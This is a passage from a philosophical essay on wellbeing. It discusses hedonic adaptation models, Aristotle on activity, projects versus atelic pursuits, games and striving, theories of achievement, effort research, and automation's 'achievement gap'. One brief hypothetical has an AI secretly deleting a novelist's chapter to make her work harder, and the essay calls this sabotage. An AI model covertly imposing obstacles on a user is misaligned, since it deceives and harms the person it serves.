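| 2 | £1.50 | £0.50 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 3 | £1.75 | £0.25 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Much later | £2.00 | £0.00 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

The surprise disappears, and the original boost shrinks by a third. If the machine then fails to pay once, that round adds 8 − 16 = −8 points, so the player is worse off for having got used to winning. But a steady £2 is still worth 8 points a round, so the equation predicts only partial adaptation. Complete adaptation would also require the baseline w₀ to fall, and an experiment lasting less than an afternoon can't show whether it does so over several years.

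The kind of surprise that affects happiness is also less clear than the equation suggests. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Participants had to learn the probabilities, and their happiness changed with surprises about them. Surprises about the amount of money, which did not help participants learn the task, had no such effect. Happiness may thus depend less on getting more than expected than on finding out that one's choices are working.

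The equation also implies that lowering a person's expectations first can make them happier later. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a delay of one hour. If an hour's delay feels like losing a pound, the weights above give −12 for the expected three hours and +16 for the two hours saved, a net gain of 4 points even though the flight is late. But the passengers would feel worse until the second announcement.

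### Why happiness might work this way

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain why evolution might favour an animal whose delight in its last meal fades, even though one that could stay delighted would seem better off. They treat happiness as a way to compare options and assume it has two limits. Feelings can only be so good or so bad, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

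Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a forager can't detect differences below 0.01. If her scale covers every harvest from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, a tree that yields 8 pieces feels only 0.002 better than one that yields 6, and she can't tell which to climb. If the scale covers only 0 to 10 pieces, the difference is 0.2 and the choice is easy. The eye adjusts in a similar way when the pupil widens in the dark.

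Rayo and Becker show that the best scale in their model is a single step. The forager feels as good as possible if she gets at least what her best choice could be expected to yield, and as bad as possible otherwise. When conditions persist from one period to the next, last period's harvest is the best guide to what she can expect now, so she is happy only if she does better than last time. Comparing herself with her neighbours helps in the same way, because bad weather that affects everyone is no evidence of whether she chose well. The step becomes a smoother curve if extreme feelings strain the body.

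In the model, once the forager is choosing well, her happiness depends entirely on luck, and her average happiness is the same in every period, however much fruit she has gathered. But the model describes what evolution would favour under certain assumptions and is not evidence of what happened. Rayo and Becker also stress that the adaptations they describe arose among hunter-gatherers and may serve people badly now.

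Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested the benefits of dissatisfaction by simulation. Their agents searched a grid for a square with food, which paid a reward r of 1, while ordinary squares paid 0. The agents learned by trial and error, but from a "subjective" reward that could differ from the food itself:

subjective reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Q is the value the agent has so far learned to expect from the action, so the middle term produces habituation. The last term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and recorded how much food the best agent of each kind obtained.

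| World | Food only | Habituating | Comparing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, food is hard to reach | low | low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because it makes agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, every empty square counts as a loss of 0.95, so the agent rates squares it has visited below squares it hasn't. An agent that responds only to food has no reason to prefer new squares until it happens to find food. Habituation helps mainly when the food moves or is hard to reach. In a simplified version with four squares, the food-only agent's estimate of the food square's value could climb to 100, and the agent stayed there long after the food had moved. For an agent that both habituated and compared, the estimate settled at about 1, and the agent left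 soon after the food moved.

The same design does harm in other conditions. If an agent's aspirations are too high, everything it tries looks bad and it learns poorly. On the large grid, where reaching the food sent the agent elsewhere, one comparing agent avoided its starting squares so strongly that it took three steps to reach food one step away. Habituation guards against this, because once an agent expects a loss on those squares, getting 0 is better than expected. When ten options were nearly equally good, comparing agents earned no more than the others (4,786 against 4,792) and were less satisfied throughout. When the options kept changing, agents with constantly rising aspirations earned the most, but their satisfaction kept falling. Aspirations can also be too low. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be satisfied on any empty square and would most likely never find the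 food.

Dubey and colleagues assume that subjective reward corresponds to happiness, and their agents are very simple learners. In a task with ten options of clearly different quality, every agent that used comparisons was beaten by UCB, a standard algorithm that has no aspirations and favours options whose value is still uncertain. So the simulations show that restlessness can be useful, but not that a good learner needs it.

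### From causes of pleasure to what is good

People's feelings respond to progress and fade when things merely stay good. A hedonist can accept all of these findings, because they concern only what causes pleasure. The findings therefore do not establish the process view that the good itself lies in progress.

To decide between the views, one has to imagine cases in which progress and the pleasure it usually brings occur separately. Suppose one writer is steadily finishing a fine novel, but depression prevents her from enjoying it. Another is delighted with her progress because faulty software shows double her real word count. In Carver and Scheier's theory, feelings depend on how fast a person thinks she is progressing, which easily explains the second writer's delight. But the theory can't settle which writer is better off. The experiments can't either, because they measured how people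 felt, and the dispute is about whether anything besides feelings matters.

Change is also different from activity. Rutledge's participants were happier when a gamble paid off, though they had done nothing to make it pay off. These results fit a life of well-timed windfalls as well as a life of working hard to write chapters, so they give little support to a process view that values writing.

A process theorist might reply that people enjoy progress because they correctly sense that it is valuable. Rayo and Becker offer a rival explanation, in which feelings guide people towards whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. If they are right, the enjoyment is poor evidence that progress has value of its own, and the process theorist needs a different argument. But their explanation doesn't show that progress lacks such value.

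The findings do affect what a hedonist should recommend. For people as they are, a series of absorbing projects at a manageable pace is probably a better source of pleasure than any possession. But that advice depends on how their feelings happen to work. Dubey and colleagues mention that an agent might have a controller that keeps its happiness high once it performs well enough. If a safe device could do that for the novelist, a hedonist would have a strong reason to recommend it, even if the novelist then lost interest in her book.

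## Wellbeing as activity done for its own sake

If the novelist accepted the device that keeps her happy and stopped writing, Aristotle would have thought she had given up most of what living well consists of, however much she enjoyed her days. *Aristotle's Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his argument that doing well at anything means performing its characteristic work well. Plants also grow and animals also perceive, but only human beings guide themselves by reason, so a human being lives well by using reason well over a full life. This includes acting bravely or generously as well as thinking, and presumably working out what a character in a novel would say next.

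One objection is that human beings are also the only animals that forge cheques, but that does not show that forging cheques is good for them. A defender can reply that reason, unlike forgery, shapes almost everything else a person does. This reply still does not show that being a good specimen of humanity makes a person's life good for them. Someone can reject this argument and still accept that living well is an activity.

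Bradshaw's *Aristotle East and West* traces how Aristotle took Plato's distinction between owning good things and using them, and applied it to abilities. Plato compared knowledge a person has but isn't using to a bird in her aviary, and knowledge she is using to a bird in her hand. In an early work, Aristotle observed that we say an animal sees even when its eyes are shut, but only because it can open them and look. He concluded that someone awake "lives more" than someone asleep.

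Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* places the highest good in using virtue, not just having it, because a person can have a virtue while asleep, when it does no good. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to someone who competes, even if there are stronger people in the crowd. On this view, talent is worth little to a novelist who never writes. Aristotle thought living well also takes friends, money and some luck, partly because people who lack them have fewer chances to act well.

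### Movements and activities

Book IX, chapter 6 of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* contrasts movements, such as building a house, with activities in a stricter sense, such as seeing. Building aims at a house that doesn't exist yet, and it ends when the house is finished. Seeing is already complete while it is happening and needs no further result.

Aristotle's test is grammatical. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, but someone who is seeing a thing has, at the same moment, seen it. Thinking passes the test, while learning and losing weight fail. Living well passes too, so it isn't a destination that people reach when their efforts are over. Bradshaw combines the test with further contrasts from Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*:

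| | Building a temple | Seeing |
|---|---|---|
| What it is for | The finished temple | Itself |
| Doing it and having done it | Never true together | Always true together |
| Its parts | Differ (laying stones, fluting columns) | All alike |
| Its speed | Fast or slow | Neither |

Walking is a problem for Aristotle's test. He lists it as a movement, but someone who is walking has surely already walked. Plotinus raised this objection in the third century, and John Ackrill raised a similar one in the twentieth. A supporter could reply that Aristotle meant walking to a particular place, since someone on her way to the shop hasn't yet walked there. But, as Ackrill pointed out, someone in the middle of hearing a symphony hasn't yet heard it, so hearing would fail the test too. The test would then classify descriptions of what people do rather than the activities themselves.

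Gonzalez (2025) replies in *The Ancient Reception of the Distinction between 'Activity' (Energeia) and 'Motion' (Kinêsis)* that walking always goes from one place to another, whereas hearing is complete as soon as someone hears anything. That may be true of walking as a physical process, but a person strolling round a park needn't be trying to get anywhere. Ackrill's result may even be welcome in a theory of wellbeing, since the same morning's work can be described as "writing a novel", which fails the test, or as "writing", which arguably passes.

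The English translation "has seen" adds to the difficulty because it suggests an earlier look. In *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, Burnyeat (2022, first published 2008) argues that the test concerns verbal aspect (roughly, whether a verb presents an action as complete), not tense. The passage survives in only one of the two families of manuscripts. Burnyeat argues that it is probably by Aristotle but doesn't belong in the *Metaphysics*, and that scholars should not read its distinction into the *Ethics*.

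Fazzo (2025), in *About the Passage in Metaphysics Θ 6.1048b18-35*, goes further and links the passage to a later, Neoplatonic reworking of Aristotle's ideas. Gonzalez defends the passage, partly because Plotinus seems to have been answering it, including its example of walking. If Burnyeat is right, the table mixes two discussions that readers should keep apart. The theory of wellbeing would be less affected, because the *Ethics* also describes building as incomplete until the end and sight as complete at any moment.

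Anyone who cites Aristotle in support of the novelist writing her own book faces a more serious problem. On the first page of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he holds that when an activity has a separate product, the product is better than the activity. This fits medicine, since nobody would rather have treatment than health. Applied to the novel, it implies that the book is better than the writing, which seems to favour having an AI write the book for her. But the product can be better than the activity without being better for the person who does it. As she writes, the novelist also uses her imagination and judgement, which remain after the book is finished.

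### How pleasure completes an activity

In Book VII of the *Ethics*, Aristotle describes pleasure as an unimpeded activity. In Book X, he instead describes it as completing an activity, like the bloom on people in their prime. Wolfsdorf's *Aristotle on Pleasure and Ἐνέργεια* distinguishes two senses of "complete" here. A thing can be complete because no part of it is missing, as pleasure is at every moment, or because it is excellent of its kind, as when Aristotle calls a fine flute player complete. Pleasure completes an activity in the second sense, by making it better.

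The player's skill also makes the music better, but it does so by producing it, whereas on Wolfsdorf's reading pleasure is an additional aspect of the playing. Enjoying an activity also makes people do it more precisely and for longer. And since a pleasure takes some of its value from the activity it belongs to, two equally intense pleasures can differ in worth, which the hedonist's sum can't account for.

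Wolfsdorf argues that the weak point of Book X is its failure to explain what pleasure is. Aristotle also sets aside whether people want life for the sake of pleasure or the reverse, because the two seem inseparable. A device that kept the novelist delighted while she did nothing in particular would separate them much more than he imagined. His theory implies that her life would be missing something, but he gives no direct argument to persuade a hedonist of this.

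### What to do after finishing

John Stuart Mill's father raised him to be a reformer. In 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realized he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. He later described a wider worry that if reformers succeeded and everyone became free and comfortable, life's pleasures might fade without struggle and hardship to sustain them. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover because it gave him a source of joy that had nothing to do with struggle.

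Arthur Schopenhauer thought everyone faces a dilemma of this kind. Wanting something is painful because one lacks it. Getting it brings brief satisfaction, followed by another want or by boredom, which is just as painful. His psychology is exaggerated. People often enjoy looking forward to dinner, and they may adapt only partly to good changes.

Kieran Setiya, in *Midlife* (2017), thinks Schopenhauer was still partly right. Setiya had a successful career as a philosopher when it began to feel hollow. He would finish a paper, publish it, and then write another. He thought the papers had some worth, and he blames the hollowness on how a project relates a person to something good. He compares pursuing a project to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". While a person is working on a project, the success she cares about is in the future. Once she succeeds, it is in the past, and the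 project is no longer part of her life.

Setiya borrows a distinction from linguistics. Telic activities, such as writing a book, aim at a finishing point. Atelic activities, such as going for a walk with no destination, have no finishing point, so a person can stop doing them but can't complete them. His example in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* is spending time with friends, which a person can do without using up what is good about it.

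His remedy is to find more value in atelic activities, which doesn't require giving up projects. Someone writing a philosophy book is also doing philosophy, and a novelist working to finish a book is also simply writing. If she values the writing, she already has what she values before the book is done.

Mill's breakdown suggests a somewhat different lesson, which Setiya also draws. Social reform is valuable because it removes evils. If that were the only kind of value, people in a world without evils would have nothing worth doing, yet reading poetry would still be worthwhile there. The distinction between these two reasons for acting doesn't match the one between telic and atelic activity. Writing a poem, for example, is telic because it has a finishing point, but it needn't solve anyone's problem.

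### In defence of projects

In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen considers a life of purely atelic activity. Someone who spends forty years strolling, smoking weed and hanging out with friends never has to wonder what to do after finishing, but the life seems repetitive and contains little to be proud of. Setiya doesn't recommend such a life, so Kauppinen also objects to Setiya's advice to value the atelic side of one's projects. A philosopher, he argues, can't work seriously on a puzzle while thinking it makes no difference whether she solves it. And if an aim is worthless, valuing the activity that serves it doesn't help. An accountant who has spent his career defrauding pensioners can't make that career worthwhile by concentrating on the elegance of his sums.

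Setiya can accept Kauppinen's claim about the accountant. The charge of incoherence seems too strong, because Setiya grants that finishing things has value and denies only that it is enough. People also try hard to win games without caring much afterwards who won. Besides, Kauppinen is writing about meaning, which he understands as whether a life merits attitudes such as pride and admiration. This differs from wellbeing, since a walk can be good for the walker without giving her anything to be proud of.

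Kauppinen is more persuasive when he denies that finished projects leave a person's life. Writing one novel may teach the novelist what is worth attempting in the next, and make her better at it. Some aims, such as mastering an instrument, are never completed. A person whose projects build on each other doesn't return to the same starting point each time. In Kauppinen's view, a common kind of midlife crisis begins when this larger progress slows. An academic's fourth book may advance her field as much as her first did, but it changes her life less.

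Kauppinen also describes a kind of activity that fits neither of Setiya's examples. Raising a child or running a dog shelter has no finishing point, yet it has an aim beyond itself, and people can do it well or badly. A canal stays dug, but abandoned dogs need care every day. Kauppinen calls such activities weakly atelic and thinks they can give a life meaning even though each day's work achieves little by itself.

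He argues that even time with friends gets part of its value from other times. Whether a barbecue is really an evening among friends depends partly on what the guests have been through together and on whether they would help if you lost your job. This is a difficulty for the idea of an activity complete at every moment, because the barbecue's value depends on more than what happens that evening, even if it needs no later result to complete it.

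Harry Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, argues that final ends, the things people want for their own sake, are useful just as means are, because having them gives people something worthwhile to do. Without them, a person would have no reason to do one thing instead of another, and would be deeply bored. So when she chooses a final end, she should consider what pursuing it would be like as well as how good it would be to reach it. A goal she could reach with one phone call might give her less to live for than a more modest goal that took years.

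Pursuing an activity for its own sake can look self-defeating. If a novelist wants to write a book only to have something to do, it is hard to see why she should care whether a chapter works, and if she doesn't care, the work will soon bore her. One reply is to separate her reason for starting from her reasons while she writes. She may start a novel because she needs an occupation, but the occupation is trying to write a good book. An AI that gave her the finished book would provide what she was trying to produce but leave her without the occupation.

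### Asking people about their activity

Psychologists have tried to measure this kind of wellbeing, which they usually call "eudaimonic". Measures of hedonic wellbeing typically ask how often people feel cheerful or sad, and often how satisfied they are with their lives. Carol Ryff's 1989 scales instead cover autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, good relationships, purpose in life and self-acceptance. People rate how much they agree, for example, that their life has been a process of learning and growth.

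In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships to thrive. The theory's questionnaires assess whether people feel free to decide how to live and capable at what they do. Others in the same tradition assess why people do things, separating interest in the activity itself from pressure or reward.

Flow is Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in a task that is hard enough to need all one's skill, as climbers and chess players describe it. In a 1989 study by Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre, 78 workers carried pagers for a week and, at each beep, recorded what they were doing, how challenging it was, how skilled they were at it and how they felt. They reported high challenge together with high skill much more often at work than in leisure, but during leisure they had a stronger wish to be doing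 what they were doing.

Csikszentmihalyi also held that people in flow are often too absorbed to notice whether they are happy, and feel happy about the experience only afterwards. If so, a hedonist who adds up momentary feelings may find little pleasure in some of the most absorbing hours of a person's life.

These questions are closer to Aristotle's concerns than questions about how cheerful people feel, but the answers still describe how a life seems to the person living it. A woman in the experience machine could sincerely report that she was growing, competent and in charge of her life. Her answers would not be enough to establish whether she was really writing.

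Critics also doubt that hedonic and eudaimonic questionnaires measure different things. Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued in 2008 that psychologists had taken the division from philosophy without good evidence for it, and that people who score high on one kind of measure generally score high on the other. In 2016, David Disabato, Kashdan and colleagues compared Ryff's model with a standard model of hedonic wellbeing in 7,617 people from 109 countries. They found a correlation of 0.96 between the two kinds of wellbeing after allowing for measurement error. Both were similarly related to traits such as curiosity and gratitude, but differed in how they related to hope and grit.

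Defenders of the distinction reply that the hedonic side of such comparisons usually includes judgements of life satisfaction as well as feelings. Ryff's self-acceptance scale includes a similar judgement, so some of the overlap comes from the wording. Mohsen Joshanloo, also in 2016, found a weaker relationship using a statistical method that lets each question reflect both kinds of wellbeing. Self-determination theory predicts a strong correlation even if the two kinds are distinct, because in that theory good feelings normally result from living well.

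Alan Waterman asked people about particular activities instead of their whole lives. People tended to enjoy activities that they felt expressed who they really were, but many activities they enjoyed did not feel expressive. In 2009, Mathew White and Paul Dolan asked people to go through the previous day and rate how pleasant and how rewarding each activity had been. Relative to other activities, time with children was more rewarding than pleasant.

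These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.96, which compares different people. Someone whose life is going well may rate it highly on every question, even though her most pleasant hours are not her most worthwhile ones. An AI helping the novelist plan her Tuesday has to choose between activities within one life, so the correlation gives it little reason to think that the most pleasant day would also be the most worthwhile.

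## Wellbeing as effort against difficulty

The effort view holds that some activities are good for people partly because they are hard. Others, such as an evening with friends, can be good without being hard. Games are the obvious test case because players deliberately make things difficult for themselves. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but won't drop it in by hand, and a marathon runner won't take a taxi to the finish line.

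*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) sets out Suits's fuller definition of a game. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball through a hoop. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, such as using a ladder. The players accept the goal and the rules because these make the activity possible. A clerk who fills in pointless forms also faces unnecessary obstacles, but she isn't playing a game, because she doesn't accept the forms for the sake of filling them in.

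Suits went on to imagine a utopia in which machines supply whatever people ask for, and argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. Someone might still build a house by hand or investigate a scientific question, but these activities would be games too, because the finished house and the answer would be available on request. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since examined what people would do in such a world. The claim that only games would remain seems too strong, because walks, music and other atelic activities don't require a problem to solve. But the effort view requires only the weaker claim that people with nothing they had to do would still have good reason to look for difficulty. Suits's main character, the Grasshopper, feared that many people would find even a life of games not worth living if they believed they were only playing.

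### Playing for the sake of the struggle

In what Nguyen calls achievement play, people play to win, either for the win itself or for the money or honour that comes with it. In striving play, a person takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen's example is playing racquetball with a spouse for health and enjoyment. If a professional offered free lessons to only one of them, a player who simply wanted more wins should accept. Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the games would become lopsided. In Twister, another example, the best moment is when everyone collapses, but the collapse is funny only if they were all trying to stay up.

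Striving players have to put their reason for playing out of mind. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept giving him money so that the game wouldn't end. The boy's plan makes sense if the struggle is the point, but people who are trying to win don't put off winning. During a game, players have to treat winning almost as if it mattered for its own sake. Afterwards, they put the tokens they fought over in a plastic bag and stop caring about them. Nguyen calls such aims disposable ends. If he is right, people can care about a goal they adopted only to have something to do. A novelist who writes because she needs an occupation would have to care about her writing in this way.

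Nguyen allows that people strive for many reasons, but emphasizes the aesthetic experience of one's own activity. A climber may enjoy the moment when her abilities are only just enough for the rock. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, replies that the main value of serious games is achievement, or succeeding at something difficult. A weightlifter's brute strength isn't especially beautiful, but lifting the weight is still hard. Hurka adds that a novice on an easy climb may be stretched as far as an expert on a much harder one. If the fit between ability and challenge were what mattered, the novice would have no reason to improve. And an experience machine could give someone sitting motionless every experience that Nguyen describes.

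The point about the machine counts against the view that striving is valuable because of how it feels, but not against striving play itself, since a climber can want the real climb. Hurka's comparison of the two climbers is less convincing as a point about wellbeing. The expert's climb is more impressive, but it may not benefit the expert more than the easy climb benefits the beginner.

Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that people can set their aims aside as neatly as Nguyen suggests. Players keep thinking about their friendships during a game, and striving easily turns into simply wanting to win. Camp dislikes Monopoly partly because the ability to enjoy ruthlessness in a game reveals something about a person's real character. Playing it may also make people quicker to notice chances to exploit others. Hurka similarly argues that many golfers want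 to play under pressure, but most feel it only when they care about the result for reasons outside the game, such as money or a career.

If the goal were disposable, only the struggle would matter. But if players go on caring who won, a defeat can hurt them for a long time, and the good of the struggle has to outweigh that hurt. The novelist is even further from Nguyen's striving player, because she wants people to read her book after she finishes it. The effort view therefore also has to explain the value of working hard towards goals that people continue to care about.

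### Difficulty and achievement

Bradford's explanation in *Achievement* covers both games and novels. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product need not be valuable, since there is nothing especially good about being on top of a mountain. But the process has to be difficult, which is why climbing Everest is an achievement and taking a helicopter to the summit isn't. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but it can be one for a man with one arm. The competence requirement rules out flukes, such as winning the lottery.

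Bradford gives a perfectionist account of how difficulty, which people usually try to avoid, could make something good. On this account, it is good to exercise certain human capacities, including the will and reason. People exercise the will whenever they make an effort, and they exercise reason when they act competently. An achievement is therefore valuable even if its product is worthless, and a good product adds further value.

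*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) retells Bradford's main example. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, but Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford judges Jones's novel to be the greater achievement. Since the books are equally good, the extra value must come from the extra difficulty.

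A greater achievement does not necessarily make the achiever's life better. Hirji separates an achievement's value from its contribution to the achiever's wellbeing, and says Bradford does the same. Someone can agree that Jones achieved more than Smith and still think Jones was much worse off, because his losses harmed him more than the achievement benefited him.

Hirji's own objection uses two poets adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes classics. Judith does housework, marries against her will, and writes middling sonnets in her little spare time. If Judith faces more difficulty than William, Bradford's account implies that her achievement has more of the value that belongs to achievements as such. It even implies that her achievement would have had less of this value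 if she had faced fewer obstacles and written much better poems.

Bradford could reply that William's achievement gains extra value from his poems, and that Judith's determination is remarkable. Both points are fair, but neither explains what Judith lost as a poet. Hirji attributes this loss to difficulties that were mostly extrinsic to writing. While William struggled to get his lines right, Judith had trouble finding time to write any, so much of her talent went unused even though her effort exercised her will.

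Achievement may not even require difficulty. Hirji describes a violinist who, after years of training, plays a very hard piece with ease. Bradford holds that the performance is no achievement for him, though it would be for most violinists. Hirji argues that his achievement is not just the training, because if he injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less with the same practice. The ease of his playing shows how far he has developed his skill.

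Hirji therefore proposes that an achievement must test the limit of one of a person's characteristic capacities, which need not be the will. This would change what a good writing coach should aim for. A coach who trains the novelist until good sentences come easily may have increased what she achieves, whereas on Bradford's account, help that makes writing easier removes some of the achievement's value unless she then attempts something harder.

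### Needless obstacles

If difficulty adds value, people seem to have a reason to make everything harder. Bradford considers someone who washes all her clothes with a washboard, which is difficult but surely not something anyone has a reason to start doing. Bradford replies that people do choose needless difficulty in their free time, for instance by baking bread when they could buy better bread. The usual reason not to use a washboard is that there are more valuable things to do, many of which are achievements too. So Bradford has to accept that hand-washing would be worth something to a person with a free afternoon and nothing better to do, which is odd but not absurd, since it could be somebody's hobby.

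Obstacles that other people impose are a harder case. Suppose an AI secretly deletes the novelist's best chapter so that she has to write it again. She now has to try harder, so on Bradford's account her finished novel may be a greater achievement. Yet most people would call this sabotage. Suits's definition suggests one difference, since players accept their obstacles voluntarily. The novelist might choose to write a chapter without the letter e, but she didn't agree to the deletion.

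Consent can't be the whole explanation, because people also do admirable things in response to difficulties nobody would choose, such as learning to walk again after a stroke. A better answer is that an effort can be good for a person even when the obstacle that made it necessary was bad for her. The good of the effort may make up for only part of the harm, so her responding well to the obstacle doesn't justify the AI in creating it.

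### The psychology of effort

Psychologists have long held that, when two options offer the same reward, people and animals learn to choose the one that takes less work. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews the evidence for this, including findings that people accept smaller rewards to avoid effort. But it also reviews evidence that effort adds value. Rats, for instance, value food more when they have worked hard for it.

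Effort could add value in two ways, which the review expresses mathematically. It might magnify the value of the result:

value of the result after effort = V + w × E × V

Here V is what the result would have been worth without effort, E is the amount of effort, and w is the weight the person gives it. If V is 10 for an acceptance letter and −10 for a rejection, E is 5 and w is 0.1, then the acceptance is worth 15 and the rejection −15, so effort makes success better and failure worse. Alternatively, effort might be rewarding in itself. The novelist would then gain something from working on a chapter even if she later threw it away, though she would still have to subtract the effort's downsides.

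Inzlicht and colleagues find some evidence that people value effort itself, though they find more evidence that effort raises the value of its results. Some people enjoy hard thinking and seek it out, and after researchers rewarded students for completing demanding tasks, the students persisted longer at unrelated ones.

The best-known research on results concerns the "IKEA effect". In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) tested it by asking people to bid their own money for things they had made. In the first experiment, with 52 participants, those who had assembled a plain storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while those who received the same box already assembled bid 48 cents. In the second, with 106 participants, people who had folded paper frogs or cranes bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for these amateur creations and 27 cents for ones that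 experts had made.

Finishing the work mattered. In a third experiment, 118 students received Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces and bid on their own set and a partner's. Students who had built their sets bid twice as much for their own as for their partner's. Students who had built their sets and then taken them apart showed no clear preference for their own, although they could have rebuilt them quickly. In another experiment, the effect also disappeared when people did not finish.

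These results fit the idea that effort magnifies the value of a result, since the effect disappeared when there was no finished result. They are not good evidence against the idea that effort is valuable in itself, because students who found the building worthwhile could still have bid low for a pile of plastic bricks.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues studied activity more directly in 2010. In one experiment, 98 students had 15 minutes to fill between two questionnaires. They could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant place to hand it in and then walk back, and they received a piece of candy either way. When both places offered the same candy, 32% chose to walk, but when the candies differed, 59% did. Apparently many of them wanted to be busy but needed an excuse. The students who walked reported feeling happier afterwards than those who waited.

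The researchers also found that walkers were happier even when they had no choice about walking, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because happier people choose to walk. Neuroscience News likewise reports that busy people are happier than idle ones even when someone forces them to be active. Walking across a campus is easy, though, so Hsee's results favour activity over idleness but don't show whether hard activities are better than easy ones.

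### Valuing the result and being better off

People's tendency to value what they worked for does not show that the work made their lives better. In a 1959 experiment that Norton and colleagues discuss, women went through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before joining a discussion group. The usual explanation of such studies is that people who have suffered for something persuade themselves that it was worth it. If the group is dull, members who persuade themselves this way are mistaken about it, and they may stay because of that mistake.

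The origami experiment suggests a similar error. When Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold cranes and guess what their fellow students would pay, the average guess was 21 cents, about four times what others had bid in the main experiment. Those who folded cranes felt attached to them and also seem to have overestimated their appeal to other people.

A hedonist can still count any extra enjoyment this brings. The experiments don't refute Bradford's view, because she locates the value in exercising the will and reason, and that value doesn't depend on how much anyone likes the product. A woman who came to regard her novel as a waste of ten years might overlook something good about those years.

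They do weaken one argument for Bradford's view. Inzlicht and colleagues describe a "martyrdom effect": people give more to a charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. Some studies find a similar effect when other people make the effort. If people tend to overrate whatever involves toil and pain, this may be why they judge Jones's agonized novel to be the greater achievement. Bradford would then need support that doesn't rely on such judgements, such as the general perfectionist claim that exercising human capacities is good.

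### The achievement gap

In 2019, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol retired from professional Go, a board game, three years after losing 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind. He said he retired because even the best human player would no longer be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, begin with his case and argue that automation can leave people with fewer achievements at work. They judge an achievement by four conditions and argue that automation weakens three of them.

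| Condition | Effect of automation |
|---|---|
| The product is valuable | Workers may move to less valuable tasks, such as maintaining machines |
| The person plays a significant part in causing it, and not just by luck | The machine does more of the producing |
| It costs the person effort, time or attention | Saving these is usually the purpose of the machine |
| The person acts voluntarily | Little direct effect |

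Danaher and Nyholm weigh the conditions together and don't treat effort as essential. They also deny that someone earns extra credit by making a task arbitrarily difficult, so they would give the woman with the washboard less credit than Bradford does. But they count Lee's victories as achievements, even though, by Suits's definition, a game's obstacles are all unnecessary. They presumably need to say that a rule isn't arbitrary when it makes a worthwhile game possible.

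How much workers lose to automation depends on their role. An engineer who designs a car and leaves the assembly to robots still does creative work. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has less to be proud of. Even people who supervise machines may have a weaker claim to the results. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, did not work out its winning moves.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the claim that automation removes some achievements from the stronger claim that it reduces opportunities for achievement on balance. Scripter accepts the weaker claim but argues that nobody has established the stronger one. If software diagnoses cancers, doctors lose the achievement of diagnosing them. But less specialized doctors can then save patients they would otherwise have lost, which Scripter calls "achievement spread". Doctors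 may also have more time for other demanding work, such as surgery, which Scripter calls an "achievement swap". An economist told Scripter that statistical software had brought about such a swap by replacing tedious calculations with difficult, more enjoyable work on models.

Whether achievement spreads is debatable. A rural doctor who relies on the software produces a more valuable result, but contributes less to it and may find the work easier. Danaher and Nyholm do not say how much weight each of these conditions should get. Scripter concedes that if a device let anyone cure any disease with a touch, using it would be no achievement, however many lives it saved. Scripter answers that diagnosis is only one part of a doctor's job and that the rest remains difficult, but this is reassuring only as long as people still do the rest.

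Scripter also argues that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe what is wrong with the warehouse job. Picking goods at high speed is still exhausting and takes some competence, so on Bradford's account it could be an achievement. Workers lose control over their work, because a scanner directs their movements and reports their pace to managers. Scripter calls this an "autonomy gap". A manager who mistook this gap for a lack of achievement might offer a prize for the fastest picker, which would give workers no more control.

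One remedy Danaher and Nyholm propose is for people to seek achievement outside work, in hobbies, sports and art. But machines can outperform people there too, as Lee found. What he lost depends on what he wanted from Go. After AlphaGo, he could no longer be the best player in the world, but he could still enjoy a close game against another person. Mathematicians now face a similar question about their work.

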